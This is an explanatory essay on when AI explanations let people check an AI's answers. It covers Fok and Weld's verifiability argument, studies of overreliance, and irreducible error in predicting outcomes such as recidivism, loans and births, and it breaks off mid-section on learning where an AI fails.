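# When explanations let people check AI outputs

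## Checking an AI's answer with the help of its explanation

Many AI systems give explanations with their answers. In the broad sense, an explanation is anything a system shows to support or account for its answer, such as highlighted facts, written reasoning, a worked solution or a cited source. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for producing explanations, partly in the hope of helping people catch the AI's mistakes. In experiments, explanations sometimes help people reject wrong answers, often make no difference, and sometimes make people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends. The effect depends largely on whether the explanation lets a person check the answer.

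Suppose a person asks an AI whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. The AI answers yes and draws the route. The person can check the answer by following the line, which takes no skill at solving mazes. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right.

Suppose a person must judge whether a defendant will commit another crime within two years. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), a study of the tone of AI explanations, used a screen for this kind of task. It showed a risk score of 7 out of 10 and attributed it to eight prior adult offences and a felony charge, adding that the lack of juvenile offences lowered the score slightly. Other systems highlight the most influential entries in the defendant's record. Researchers call this a feature-importance explanation, where features are the facts about a case that the AI receives as input. A reader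 can confirm that the record lists eight offences and agree that a long record is a bad sign, but neither step establishes that this defendant will reoffend, since people with the same record can differ in whether they reoffend.

Courts face the second problem when they use risk scores. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) note that judges and parole boards routinely consult these scores. On one set of Florida cases, they found that COMPAS, a widely used scoring tool, was right 65% of the time. Lay people who read short descriptions of the same defendants, and who learned the true outcome after each guess, were right 64% of the time. About one in three COMPAS scores was therefore wrong, and a list of influential features does not show which ones.

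### AI-advised decisions

Both cases are AI-advised decisions, in which an AI recommends an answer to a single question, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final choice. People also use explanations to debug models, audit them for regulators and learn something new about a subject. An explanation that serves those purposes well may be of little use to someone deciding whether to accept a single answer.

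Verification means finding out whether a particular answer is correct. Verifiability is how well and how easily a given person can do that with a given explanation. A page of algebra can therefore be highly verifiable for a mathematician but barely verifiable for a non-mathematician.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measure overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, so someone who accepts eight out of ten wrong answers has an overreliance of 80%. The opposite fault, underreliance, means rejecting a correct answer.

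Complementary performance occurs when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a stricter test than whether the AI improves the person's score, which can happen without any checking. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time, any explanation that persuades the person to accept every answer will raise the person's score to 90%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that earlier reports of benefits from explanations all came from settings where the AI alone beat both the person and the team. They ran their own studies with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Teams achieved complementary performance, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

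### Trust, prediction and understanding

Researchers have often judged explanations by whether people trust the AI more or can predict its output, but neither measure shows whether people can verify that output.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. The two can move in opposite directions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and supported it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four photographs of meals it treated as similar. The 65 participants who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when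 it listed ingredients, by 3.68 to 3.44 on a five-point scale. Yet when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs.

Predicting an AI's output is a separate skill from checking it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Buçinca's team tested this too, with a different group of participants, who predicted the AI's decisions with 64% accuracy for either kind of explanation. A designer who relied on that test would have missed the difference in how well people caught errors.

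In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found that seeing how a formula works can help people predict its output but make them worse at correcting its mistakes. They asked 1,250 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. People who saw the weights of a version with only two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, were the best at predicting its output. But when an apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. The visible weights showed the cause of this mistake, yet people who saw them, in the two-input version or in one with eight inputs, stayed closer to the mistaken price than people who did not. A second experiment with 750 participants gave the same result. The researchers suspect information overload,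 because the gap essentially disappeared when they added a note pointing out the unusual layout. Transparency therefore need not always make people worse at correcting mistakes.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides notation that separates understanding a model from verifying its answer. For a case X, let f(X) be the true answer and g(X) the model's answer. The model's error, z(X), is 1 when f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 when they agree. Understanding the model, or predicting its output, means knowing something about g. Verifying an answer means finding z for one case, which also depends on f, so someone could know every weight in a model and still not know whether its latest answer is true.

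Verifiability can also be measured in its own right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a justification enables a reader to assess whether an answer is correct. The paper sorts answers into four groups by whether the AI was right and whether a rater judged the answer correctly without the justification. It then takes raters' accuracy with the justification in each group and averages the four figures, weighting them equally. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer has a plain accuracy of 90% but scores only 50% on this measure, the same as guessing.

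### Fok and Weld's claim

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023, revised 2024) argues that explanations improve AI-advised decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a maze has a solution. If it doesn't draw the route, a person can accept the answer unchecked, which makes the pair exactly as accurate as the AI, or solve the maze unaided, which makes the AI's answer useless. If it does draw the route, the person can accept the answers that prove correct and work only on the others. The pair can then be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even if the AI is the less accurate of the two.

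Fok and Weld concede that this may look self-evident, but much of explainable AI has aimed instead at faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. They argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support this. The researchers simulated the AI and generated the routes themselves, so the routes described no model's reasoning, but participants could still check them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the same criterion, which they call "verifiability without transparency": a user decides whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or its supporting argument, without access to the model's internal state.

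Fok and Weld also make a more pessimistic claim, that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This claim depends on which tasks people bring to AI systems, so it could be false or become outdated even if their first claim is true. They base their case partly on a survey of earlier experiments, most of which used feature-importance explanations. Microsoft's design guidance page *Verification-focused explanations* takes up the constructive side of the argument, recommending explanations that supply evidence for checking an answer. It also warns designers to test these explanations with actual users, because measures against overreliance can backfire.

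### A spectrum of cases

Verification is usually a matter of degree, and Fok and Weld arrange cases along a spectrum. At one end they place two kinds of problem where no explanation can help. In the first, the outcome is independent of the problem's features, as when someone tries to predict a coin toss from the date on the coin. In the second, all the AI's errors are random, meaning that nothing visible in a case predicts whether the AI will get it wrong. But a person can still spot a random error in a maze solution, because the line runs through a wall. The second condition therefore applies most clearly where the person has only the case's features to go on and no separate way to test the answer.

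Problems at the other end are intractable to solve but easy to check once someone supplies a solution, which computer scientists call a certificate. Large mazes resemble these problems. Even then, the check may confirm one answer but not its opposite. For example, a drawn route that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

Fok and Weld use variants of the maze to illustrate intermediate cases. If the AI highlights only the first 90% of the route, the person has a little searching left to do, but the explanation may still save enough effort to be useful. If the maze has three exits and the person must decide which is nearest, a route to the recommended exit helps very little, because the person knows nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest route to all three exits would restore complementary performance. That seems too generous, because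 the person could compare the three routes at a glance but would have to trust that each was the shortest to its exit.

### What perfect checking is worth

A small calculation by Fok and Weld shows how much a checkable explanation can contribute even when the AI is poor. The task is to sort images into 1,000 classes. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly whether it is right. Avery, working alone, is 80% accurate, and Blake is 50% accurate. Each accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise solves the problem unaided. Their expected accuracies are:

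- Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%
- Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, or 55%

In general, if the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, the pair is right with probability a + (1 − a)h. The gain over the person alone is a(1 − h), which is 2 percentage points for Avery and 5 for Blake. The weaker person gains more because the AI's correct answers more often replace a mistake.

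The formula assumes that Avery is just as accurate on the images the AI gets wrong as on the rest. The pair's accuracy stays at 80% if the AI succeeds only on images that Avery would have classified correctly, and reaches 90% if it succeeds only on images that Avery would have misclassified.

The gain also depends heavily on perfect checking. Suppose that Avery still recognises every correct answer but accepts one wrong answer in five. The pair's accuracy falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 68%, well below Avery's accuracy alone. With an AI this weak, Avery does better than working alone only by accepting fewer than about 3% of its wrong answers, and Blake only by accepting fewer than about 11%.

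Fok and Weld devised the example to criticise a common standard called appropriate reliance, which asks people to accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Avery and Blake both meet that standard almost perfectly, yet one human-AI pair is right far more often than the other. The standard also depends on hindsight. If two loan applicants have identical files and only one later defaults, a lender who accepted the same favourable prediction for both relied on the AI appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two, themselves or the AI, was more likely to be right, and they treat the pair's accuracy as the better goal.

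### Person, task and explanation

Where a case falls on the spectrum depends on the person, the task and the explanation. Psychologists studying group problem-solving had already identified similar conditions. Fok and Weld recount that a group working on a puzzle often needs only one member who has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. Demonstration requires a shared vocabulary or system of rules, enough information to determine a solution, listeners who know enough to recognise a correct solution, and a member with the ability, motivation and time to present it.

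Whether a person can check an answer depends partly on their knowledge and willingness to make the effort. Even to check a route through a maze, they must know that it may not cross a wall. A check that a computer performs instantly can also require more attention than a human reader can give. Zhang and colleagues contrast comparing two entries in a schedule, which anyone can do, with verifying a long proof in one pass. Checking also depends on the task, which determines how fully the available information settles the answer and how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one.

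How easily a person can check an AI's answer depends on both the content and the form of its explanation. A route written as "left, up, right, up" contains the same information as a coloured line but takes much more work to check. A convenient form is not enough on its own, because the content also has to establish the answer. A reader can confirm where Albert Einstein was born if the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace. But if the AI highlights a film reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still cannot tell whether the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, as in Fok and Weld's example.

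## Outcomes that the available information does not determine

How much a person can verify depends on how far the available information determines the outcome. A person can check whether a drawn route reaches the exit of a maze by tracing it on the layout, but a loan application does not determine whether the borrower will repay.

Let X stand for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. For any outcome that varies, there are three possibilities:

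- Y is independent of X if knowing the features leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged, so that P(Y | X) = P(Y). The date on a coin tells nobody how the coin will land.
- Y is partly determined by X if the features change the probabilities but at least some cases could still go either way. A long criminal record makes another arrest more likely without making it certain.
- Y is fully determined by X if each set of features allows only one outcome, so that Y = f(X). Whether a maze has a route follows from its layout, even if nobody has yet found one.

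An AI can also make unpredictable errors about a fully determined outcome, but there the right answer is at least contained in the case.

### Irreducible error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people "observationally identical" if they share the same value on every feature. If g(X) is the model's prediction, its expected squared error splits into two parts:

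E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(g(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with the same X. The remaining term is the learning error, which measures how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those people. If repayment counts as 1 and default as 0, that average is the probability p of repayment, and the variance is p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1.

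A better algorithm or more training cases can reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. The irreducible error can fall only if the task changes, for example if new features are added that separate people who previously looked the same.

An explanation computed from an applicant's file, X, cannot reduce the uncertainty that the file leaves about whether they will repay, Y. Two applicants with identical files receive the same prediction and the same explanation, even if one repays and the other defaults. A language model may word the two explanations differently, but the difference comes from random sampling and is unrelated to who will repay. If E is the explanation, then P(Y | X, E) = P(Y | X). This holds for both a list of influential features and a page of careful reasoning, however faithful they are to the model. Such an explanation can still help a person notice a learning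 error or a fact in the file that they had missed.

### A loan example

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical files and 700 of them will repay. The AI predicts "repay" for all of them and is right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do from the files. No explanation based on the files can show which 300 applicants will default.

Suppose a loan officer learns by telephone that 200 of the applicants have just lost their jobs, and that only 20% of people in that position repay. The officer overrides the AI for those 200 and accepts its answer for the rest.

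| Applicants | Number | Repay | Default | Officer's answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their job | 200 | 40 | 160 | Default | 160 |
| Kept their job | 800 | 660 | 140 | Repay | 660 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | | 820 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 82%. The irreducible error falls from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.1475, the weighted average of the variances in the two groups. The whole gain comes from facts about a case that the officer has and the AI does not. An explanation might help the officer use those facts by showing that the AI had not used employment, but a single list of the AI's inputs would show this for all 1,000 applicants.

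### How far real outcomes are determined

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest early test of these limits, the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables per family, mostly collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams also received the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The six outcomes included the child's school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff.

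The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than giving every family the average. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.05 means that the squared error was only 5% lower than it would be if every family were given the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that choice of method was not the main obstacle.

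Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the data had missed. Some important events happened after age nine. One girl's father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy at an online school had a bad term when he moved his lessons to the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. Other facts existed earlier, but the survey had missed them or recorded them too coarsely. One girl had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning. Another had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest available answer but didn't capture the physical fights and calls to the police at home. The interviews cannot prove that these circumstances caused the grades, and the researchers deliberately chose many children whose grades the best model had predicted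 badly. But the interviews show how children with similar records could get very different grades.

Six outcomes are too few to support a general conclusion about life outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than predicting the average. But R² varied widely, reaching 0.63 for whether a child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Higher scores may be possible, because the researchers used standard methods and did not test newer ones, such as models pretrained on many different tables of data.

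Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to treating any such score as the limit of how well an outcome can be predicted. They argue that error is irreducible only relative to a particular set of information, and that nobody can know when all the useful information has been collected. This is a good reason not to call school grades inherently unpredictable. But it doesn't make an explanation computed from today's features any more useful, because the person reading it has to decide with today's information.

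A study of Dutch births helps separate chance from missing information. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 contest in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. Some used government registers covering about six million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. The contest scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of actual parents a model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The best score was 0.59 with the registers and 0.76 with the survey. A language model and another neural network trained on people's life histories each scored 0.57 on the register data.

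The survey's main advantage was its question about whether people intended to have a child. A simple model using only that answer scored 0.64. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates its scores, but the best survey model also made smaller errors than the best register model when the researchers tested both on the same people. The researchers then simulated chance in conception, pregnancy and contraception, and estimated that a model with all the relevant information would score between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the data and the assumed rate of contraceptive failure. The true limit could be lower, because the simulation left out chance in work and relationships, or higher, because better biological data might predict some of what it treated as chance. On these estimates, chance makes perfect prediction impossible but explains only part of the models' shortfall. A person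 who knows a couple's plans could therefore improve on a model that uses only their official records.

### Testing whether experts have side information

Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's does not show whether the expert has information the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with an outcome Y = X + U + noise, where the algorithm sees only X and the expert sees both X and U. An expert who combines the two poorly can be less accurate than the algorithm and still have useful information about U.

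Their test pairs cases that have identical features X and randomly swaps the expert's decisions within pairs. If the expert used only X, the swaps should be as likely to improve the decisions as to worsen them. The researchers repeat this many times and count how often the altered decisions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the expert must have used information that no algorithm could extract from X.

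The test was applied to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 on a standard risk score, based on nine patient characteristics, would have been right 79% of the time. But that rule would have missed 27% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors missed about 1%. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an imbalance (p < 0.001).

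Admission itself could have affected the recorded outcome, because urgent treatment in hospital counted as evidence that a patient had needed admission. The paper points out that a specialist usually made the treatment decision, and that discharged patients who died or came back within 30 days were also counted. These safeguards reduce the problem but do not remove it.

Exact matches become rare as the number of features grows, and two X-rays are almost never identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace identical cases with cases that a chosen class of models cannot tell apart. They call this algorithmic indistinguishability. For a class of models F, a group of cases S is α-indistinguishable if every model f in F satisfies

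|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The method divides all cases into groups in which no model in the class has much power to predict which members will have the outcome, provided α is small. Within each group, it measures the covariance between the expert's prediction, Ŷ, and the outcome, which is how far the two rise and fall together. For models that give yes-or-no answers, a covariance larger in magnitude than √(α/2) shows that no model in the class can fully account for the expert's information.

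The same quantity gives a minimum for the expert's contribution. Fitting a straight line that predicts Y from Ŷ within a group reduces the squared error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). Since Ŷ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)². The models in the class can recover at most 2α of this advantage. In the loan example, all the files are identical, so α is 0. The covariance between the officer's answers and repayment is 0.66 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.10, so the reduction is at least 0.04. The actual reduction is 0.0625, from 0.21 to 0.1475, as calculated above.

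Alur, Raghavan and Shah tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a collapsed lung. Over the whole set, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But all eight models gave a positive answer for the same 148 patients (29.6%), so they cleared none of the healthy patients in that group. The radiologists cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those healthy patients, while detecting 84%, 73% and 93% of the real cases.

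The radiologists' judgments clearly carried information that the models' answers lacked, but following them directly would have improved accuracy little or not at all. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. Accepting every positive answer would therefore have given 106 correct diagnoses, and following the radiologists would have given 107, 97 and 107. Their judgments would be more useful if a false alarm did more harm than a missed case, or if they were one input to a further calculation.

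The radiologists didn't have side information about the patients either, since they saw only the X-rays. They found something in the images that eight particular models had missed. This is learning error, which might disappear with a better model. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so shared habits of reading X-rays may explain some of the radiologists' agreement with those answers.

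A second experiment comes closer to testing true side information. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded, while the algorithm received only 33 features taken from each photograph. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human participants. But among groups that the algorithm scored alike, human guesses still helped predict which had succeeded.

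Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the emergency patients to see whether the doctors' information could improve decisions. They divided the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not separate further. Adding the doctors' judgments reduced the average squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 new patients, too small a difference to rule out chance. A more selective policy consulted doctors for only one of the seven groups and automated 86% of decisions. Among patients who did not need to be admitted, it reduced the share admitted from 77% to 54%. But it identified only 97.4% of those who did need admission, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. Evidence that experts know something extra is a reason to look for a way to use it, but it does not prove that letting them override the AI will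 help.

### When only a probability can be right

If a loan applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, nobody can verify today that they will repay, but a lender can check whether 70% is a good estimate. *As good as it gets?* (2024), a paper on estimating the best achievable predictions, cites Wright and Goodwin's view that an outcome is predictable if forecasters can produce well-calibrated probabilities and the true probabilities are not too spread out across the possible outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance turn out as predicted.

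Checking calibration takes many cases. A single loan is compatible with a 70% chance of repayment whether the borrower repays or defaults, and even 100 past loans would leave a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. An explanation can supply this evidence by reporting, for example, that 700 of 1,000 earlier applicants with the same file repaid, which a lender with access to the records could confirm. A list of the features that most influenced the prediction does not supply it.

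Calibration is also a weak standard, because a forecaster can meet it by giving everyone the average probability. In the loan example, forecasting 70% for every applicant is calibrated, and so is forecasting 20% for those who have lost their jobs and 82.5% for the others. Both sets are correct given the information they use, but only the second helps the officer decide whom to refuse. Checking a probability therefore includes asking whether it leaves out something the person knows.

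### Judging reliance by outcomes or by strategy

Uncertain outcomes also make it harder to judge whether a person relied on the AI appropriately. Under the common standard, which Fok and Weld call outcome-graded reliance, the judgment depends on whether the AI's answer proved correct. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the answer when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would, and reject it otherwise.

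Fok and Weld object that the outcome-graded standard judges a decision by results that were not known when it was made. In their view, a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has bad luck did not choose badly. They also call the standard nondeterministic, because decisions on identical loan files can receive opposite grades under it. In another of their examples, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and accepts the answer of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Under the outcome-graded standard, this is inappropriate on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

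The loan example shows how large the distortion can be. The officer who knows about the job losses uses that information as well as possible, yet still accepts 140 of the AI's 300 wrong answers, an overreliance of 47% by the usual measure. An officer who has only the files should accept every answer, which gives an overreliance of 100%. A researcher who saw only these percentages might blame the officers for errors that neither could have detected.

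The strategy-graded standard has its own difficulty because what a person should expect depends on the information they use. Fok and Weld consider several strategies. A person who goes only by past accuracy will always defer to whichever party has the better record, and so cannot achieve complementary performance. Someone who also considers the case at hand can do better, like a photographer who overrides automatic exposure in snow. Someone who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives may scrutinise only its negative answers. Each strategy requires the person to estimate how they and the AI would perform on similar cases. If those estimates are poor, a strategy that looks sensible can make the pair less accurate.

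The outcome-graded standard is practical for experiments because it requires no such estimates, only the AI's answers, the person's decisions and the actual outcomes. If researchers randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, both groups face the same kind of unavoidable error, so researchers can still detect an effect of the explanation by comparing the groups' rates of overreliance. They must also check that people have not started rejecting more answers in general, whether right or wrong. The objection about identical loans does not apply when the features fully determine the outcome, because identical cases then always have the same correct answer. For example, a person who accepts a route that runs through a wall has missed an error they could have seen.

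## Random errors and errors that follow a pattern

When a case contains all the information needed to determine its answer, as a maze does, a person could in principle find every wrong answer an AI gives. Whether people actually do depends partly on which cases the AI gets wrong.

A systematic error recurs in a recognisable kind of case. If a bird-identification app often confuses two species of woodpecker, its users can learn to distrust it whenever they see a woodpecker. Random errors are equally likely in every kind of case a person can pick out, so users can't learn when to distrust the AI more. Formally, errors are random when P(z = 1 | V) = P(z = 1), where V is everything a person can see in a case before reading the AI's answer, and z = 1 again marks a wrong answer.

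Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on what information the observer has. Suppose the app fails on every photograph from one model of camera. An engineer who can read the file's camera data sees a pattern, but the errors look random to a user who sees only the picture.

### Two ways to catch an error

A person can catch errors by knowing where the AI fails. The user of the bird app overrides it on woodpeckers without examining each answer. From the AI's record, the user can tell only how likely an answer is to be wrong, so they will sometimes reject a correct one. They also have to identify the bird some other way.

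A person can also catch an error by checking the answer itself, for example by tracing a route the AI has drawn through a maze. They don't need to know the AI's track record, so they can catch even its first mistake.

### What a pattern is worth

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If the AI's errors are random and the person cannot check its answers, the person does best by accepting every answer, which gives 80% accuracy. The AI is still right 80% of the time in any group of cases the person picks out, so overriding it lowers accuracy in that group from 80% to 70%.

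Solving each problem independently doesn't help either. If the question is yes-or-no and the person and the AI make mistakes independently, the AI is right and the person wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases. The reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time, and the person should still accept its answer.

Now suppose that all the AI's errors fall in a recognisable quarter of cases, where it is right only 20% of the time. It is still right 80% of the time overall, because 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the person overrides it in that quarter and accepts its answers elsewhere, the pair's accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 92.5%. The benefit shrinks as the errors spread out:

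| AI's accuracy in the quarter | AI's accuracy elsewhere | Accept everything | Override in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% | 92.5% |
| 40% | 93.3% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 60% | 86.7% | 80% | 82.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 77.5% |

In general, overriding the AI in a share q of cases changes the pair's accuracy by q(h − a), where h and a are the person's and the AI's accuracy in those cases. Overriding the AI where it fails therefore helps only if the person is more accurate there. If people also found that quarter difficult and were right only 30% of the time, the pair would reach 82.5% instead of 92.5%. On yes-or-no questions, reversing the AI's answers in that quarter would bring the pair to 95%, because answers that are right 20% of the time are right 80% of the time when reversed.

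Even when the AI's errors are random, accepting all its answers is not always best, because the person's own errors may follow a pattern. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time on a familiar half of the cases and 45% on the other half, which still averages 70%. Someone who knows this can answer the familiar half alone, accept the AI's answers on the rest, and be right 87.5% of the time.

### Random errors in answers that people can check

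Fok and Weld write that contexts where all the AI's errors are random "afford no verification whatsoever". Factoring is a counterexample. Suppose an AI has to factor numbers that are each the product of two primes, and it fails on a random 20% of them, with no sign in the number that it will fail. Given 8,633, it might answer 83 × 103 instead of the correct 89 × 97. Multiplying 83 by 103 gives 8,549, so the answer is wrong. The same check catches every error, even if training has made the AI's mistakes sound more convincing.

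Multiplication verifies the answer equally well whether or not the errors follow a pattern. Random errors therefore do not prevent people from checking the AI's answers, although they make it useless to know where it fails. Fok and Weld's example of Avery and Blake fits this, because their perfect checking does not depend on any pattern in the AI's errors.

The claim holds for tasks where people have no separate way to test the answer. Someone predicting from a criminal record whether a defendant will reoffend can only look for the kinds of defendant the AI tends to misjudge, and if the errors are random, there is no such pattern to find. Fok and Weld probably had such tasks in mind, since most of the experiments they surveyed involved them. But people can't verify answers in these tasks because they have no separate test. Even if the errors followed a pattern, people could make better decisions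 on average but still couldn't establish whether a particular answer was right.

On a stronger reading, "random" means that errors are unrelated to anything the person can see, including the AI's answer and its explanation. The claim is then true by definition, because no check can work. The AI's factoring errors are not random in this sense, because a person can detect a wrong pair of factors by multiplying them.

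Random errors can be an advantage when answers are easy to check. If each attempt at factoring a number has an independent 80% chance of success, a person who rejects wrong answers and asks again will get the right factors for 96% of numbers within two attempts and 99.2% within three. Asking again doesn't help if the AI always fails on the same numbers.

### Asking the same question again

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which adds a second kind of randomness. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) usually asked a model each question at least 30 times. They split its error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between runs.

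An error can vary between runs and still follow a pattern across cases. In every task and leading model that Hägele and colleagues tested, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the model reasoned for longer. When they compared attempts at the same question, the long attempts were less consistent than the short ones but about as accurate. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a visible sign that another run would give a different answer.

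Asking a model the same question several times reduces only the errors that vary between runs. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and a person takes the majority answer from three runs. If every run has an independent 80% chance of being right on every question, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and unanimous answers are right 98% of the time. If the model always gets the same fifth of questions wrong, all three runs always agree and are right only 80% of the time. A person who sees three matching answers to a single question can't tell which case applies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from one model on difficult science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

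Researchers disagree about whether larger models' errors are more random. Hägele and colleagues reported that, in several settings, variance made up a larger share of the error in larger models, especially on hard questions. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) attribute this result to the way inconsistency was measured. They showed that a model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum inconsistency score of 1, because its only error departs from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. The score can therefore rise simply because a model becomes more accurate. They also applied four other measures of inconsistency to the same data, and all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families.

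This objection weakens the finding about long reasoning less. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, so the flaw in the measure should, if anything, have hidden that trend.

### Learning where an AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how well people learn an AI's failures from experience. The paper defines an AI's error boundary as a function that gives, for each input, whether the AI's answer is correct. An error boundary is parsimonious if a short rule describes it. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is more parsimonious than a rule that adds "and for younger patients with low blood pressure". A boundary is stochastic to the extent that the rule fails to separate errors from correct answers.

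The researchers give three reasons a boundary may be stochastic. The AI may have learned a simple rule that gets some unusual cases wrong, the person may not see features that the AI uses, or the outcome itself may be partly unpredictable.

They tested these ideas with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the player either accepted its answer or pressed a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing paid nothing. The true rule for defects was arbitrary, so players could learn which objects Marvin got wrong but not how to judge the objects themselves. With these payments, accepting an answer paid more on average than computing only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

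Even a simple boundary took time to learn. One player faced a Marvin that failed on every small circle. The player first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds worked out that colour was irrelevant.

Players earned less when two combinations of features led to errors than when only one did. Earnings also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because players had more possible patterns to consider. For a given number of features, players did better when the rule for errors included more of them. Such a rule covers fewer objects, so Marvin made fewer mistakes.

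To test stochastic boundaries, the researchers varied how often Marvin failed on objects inside and outside the pattern. The payments imply these average earnings for each answer accepted:

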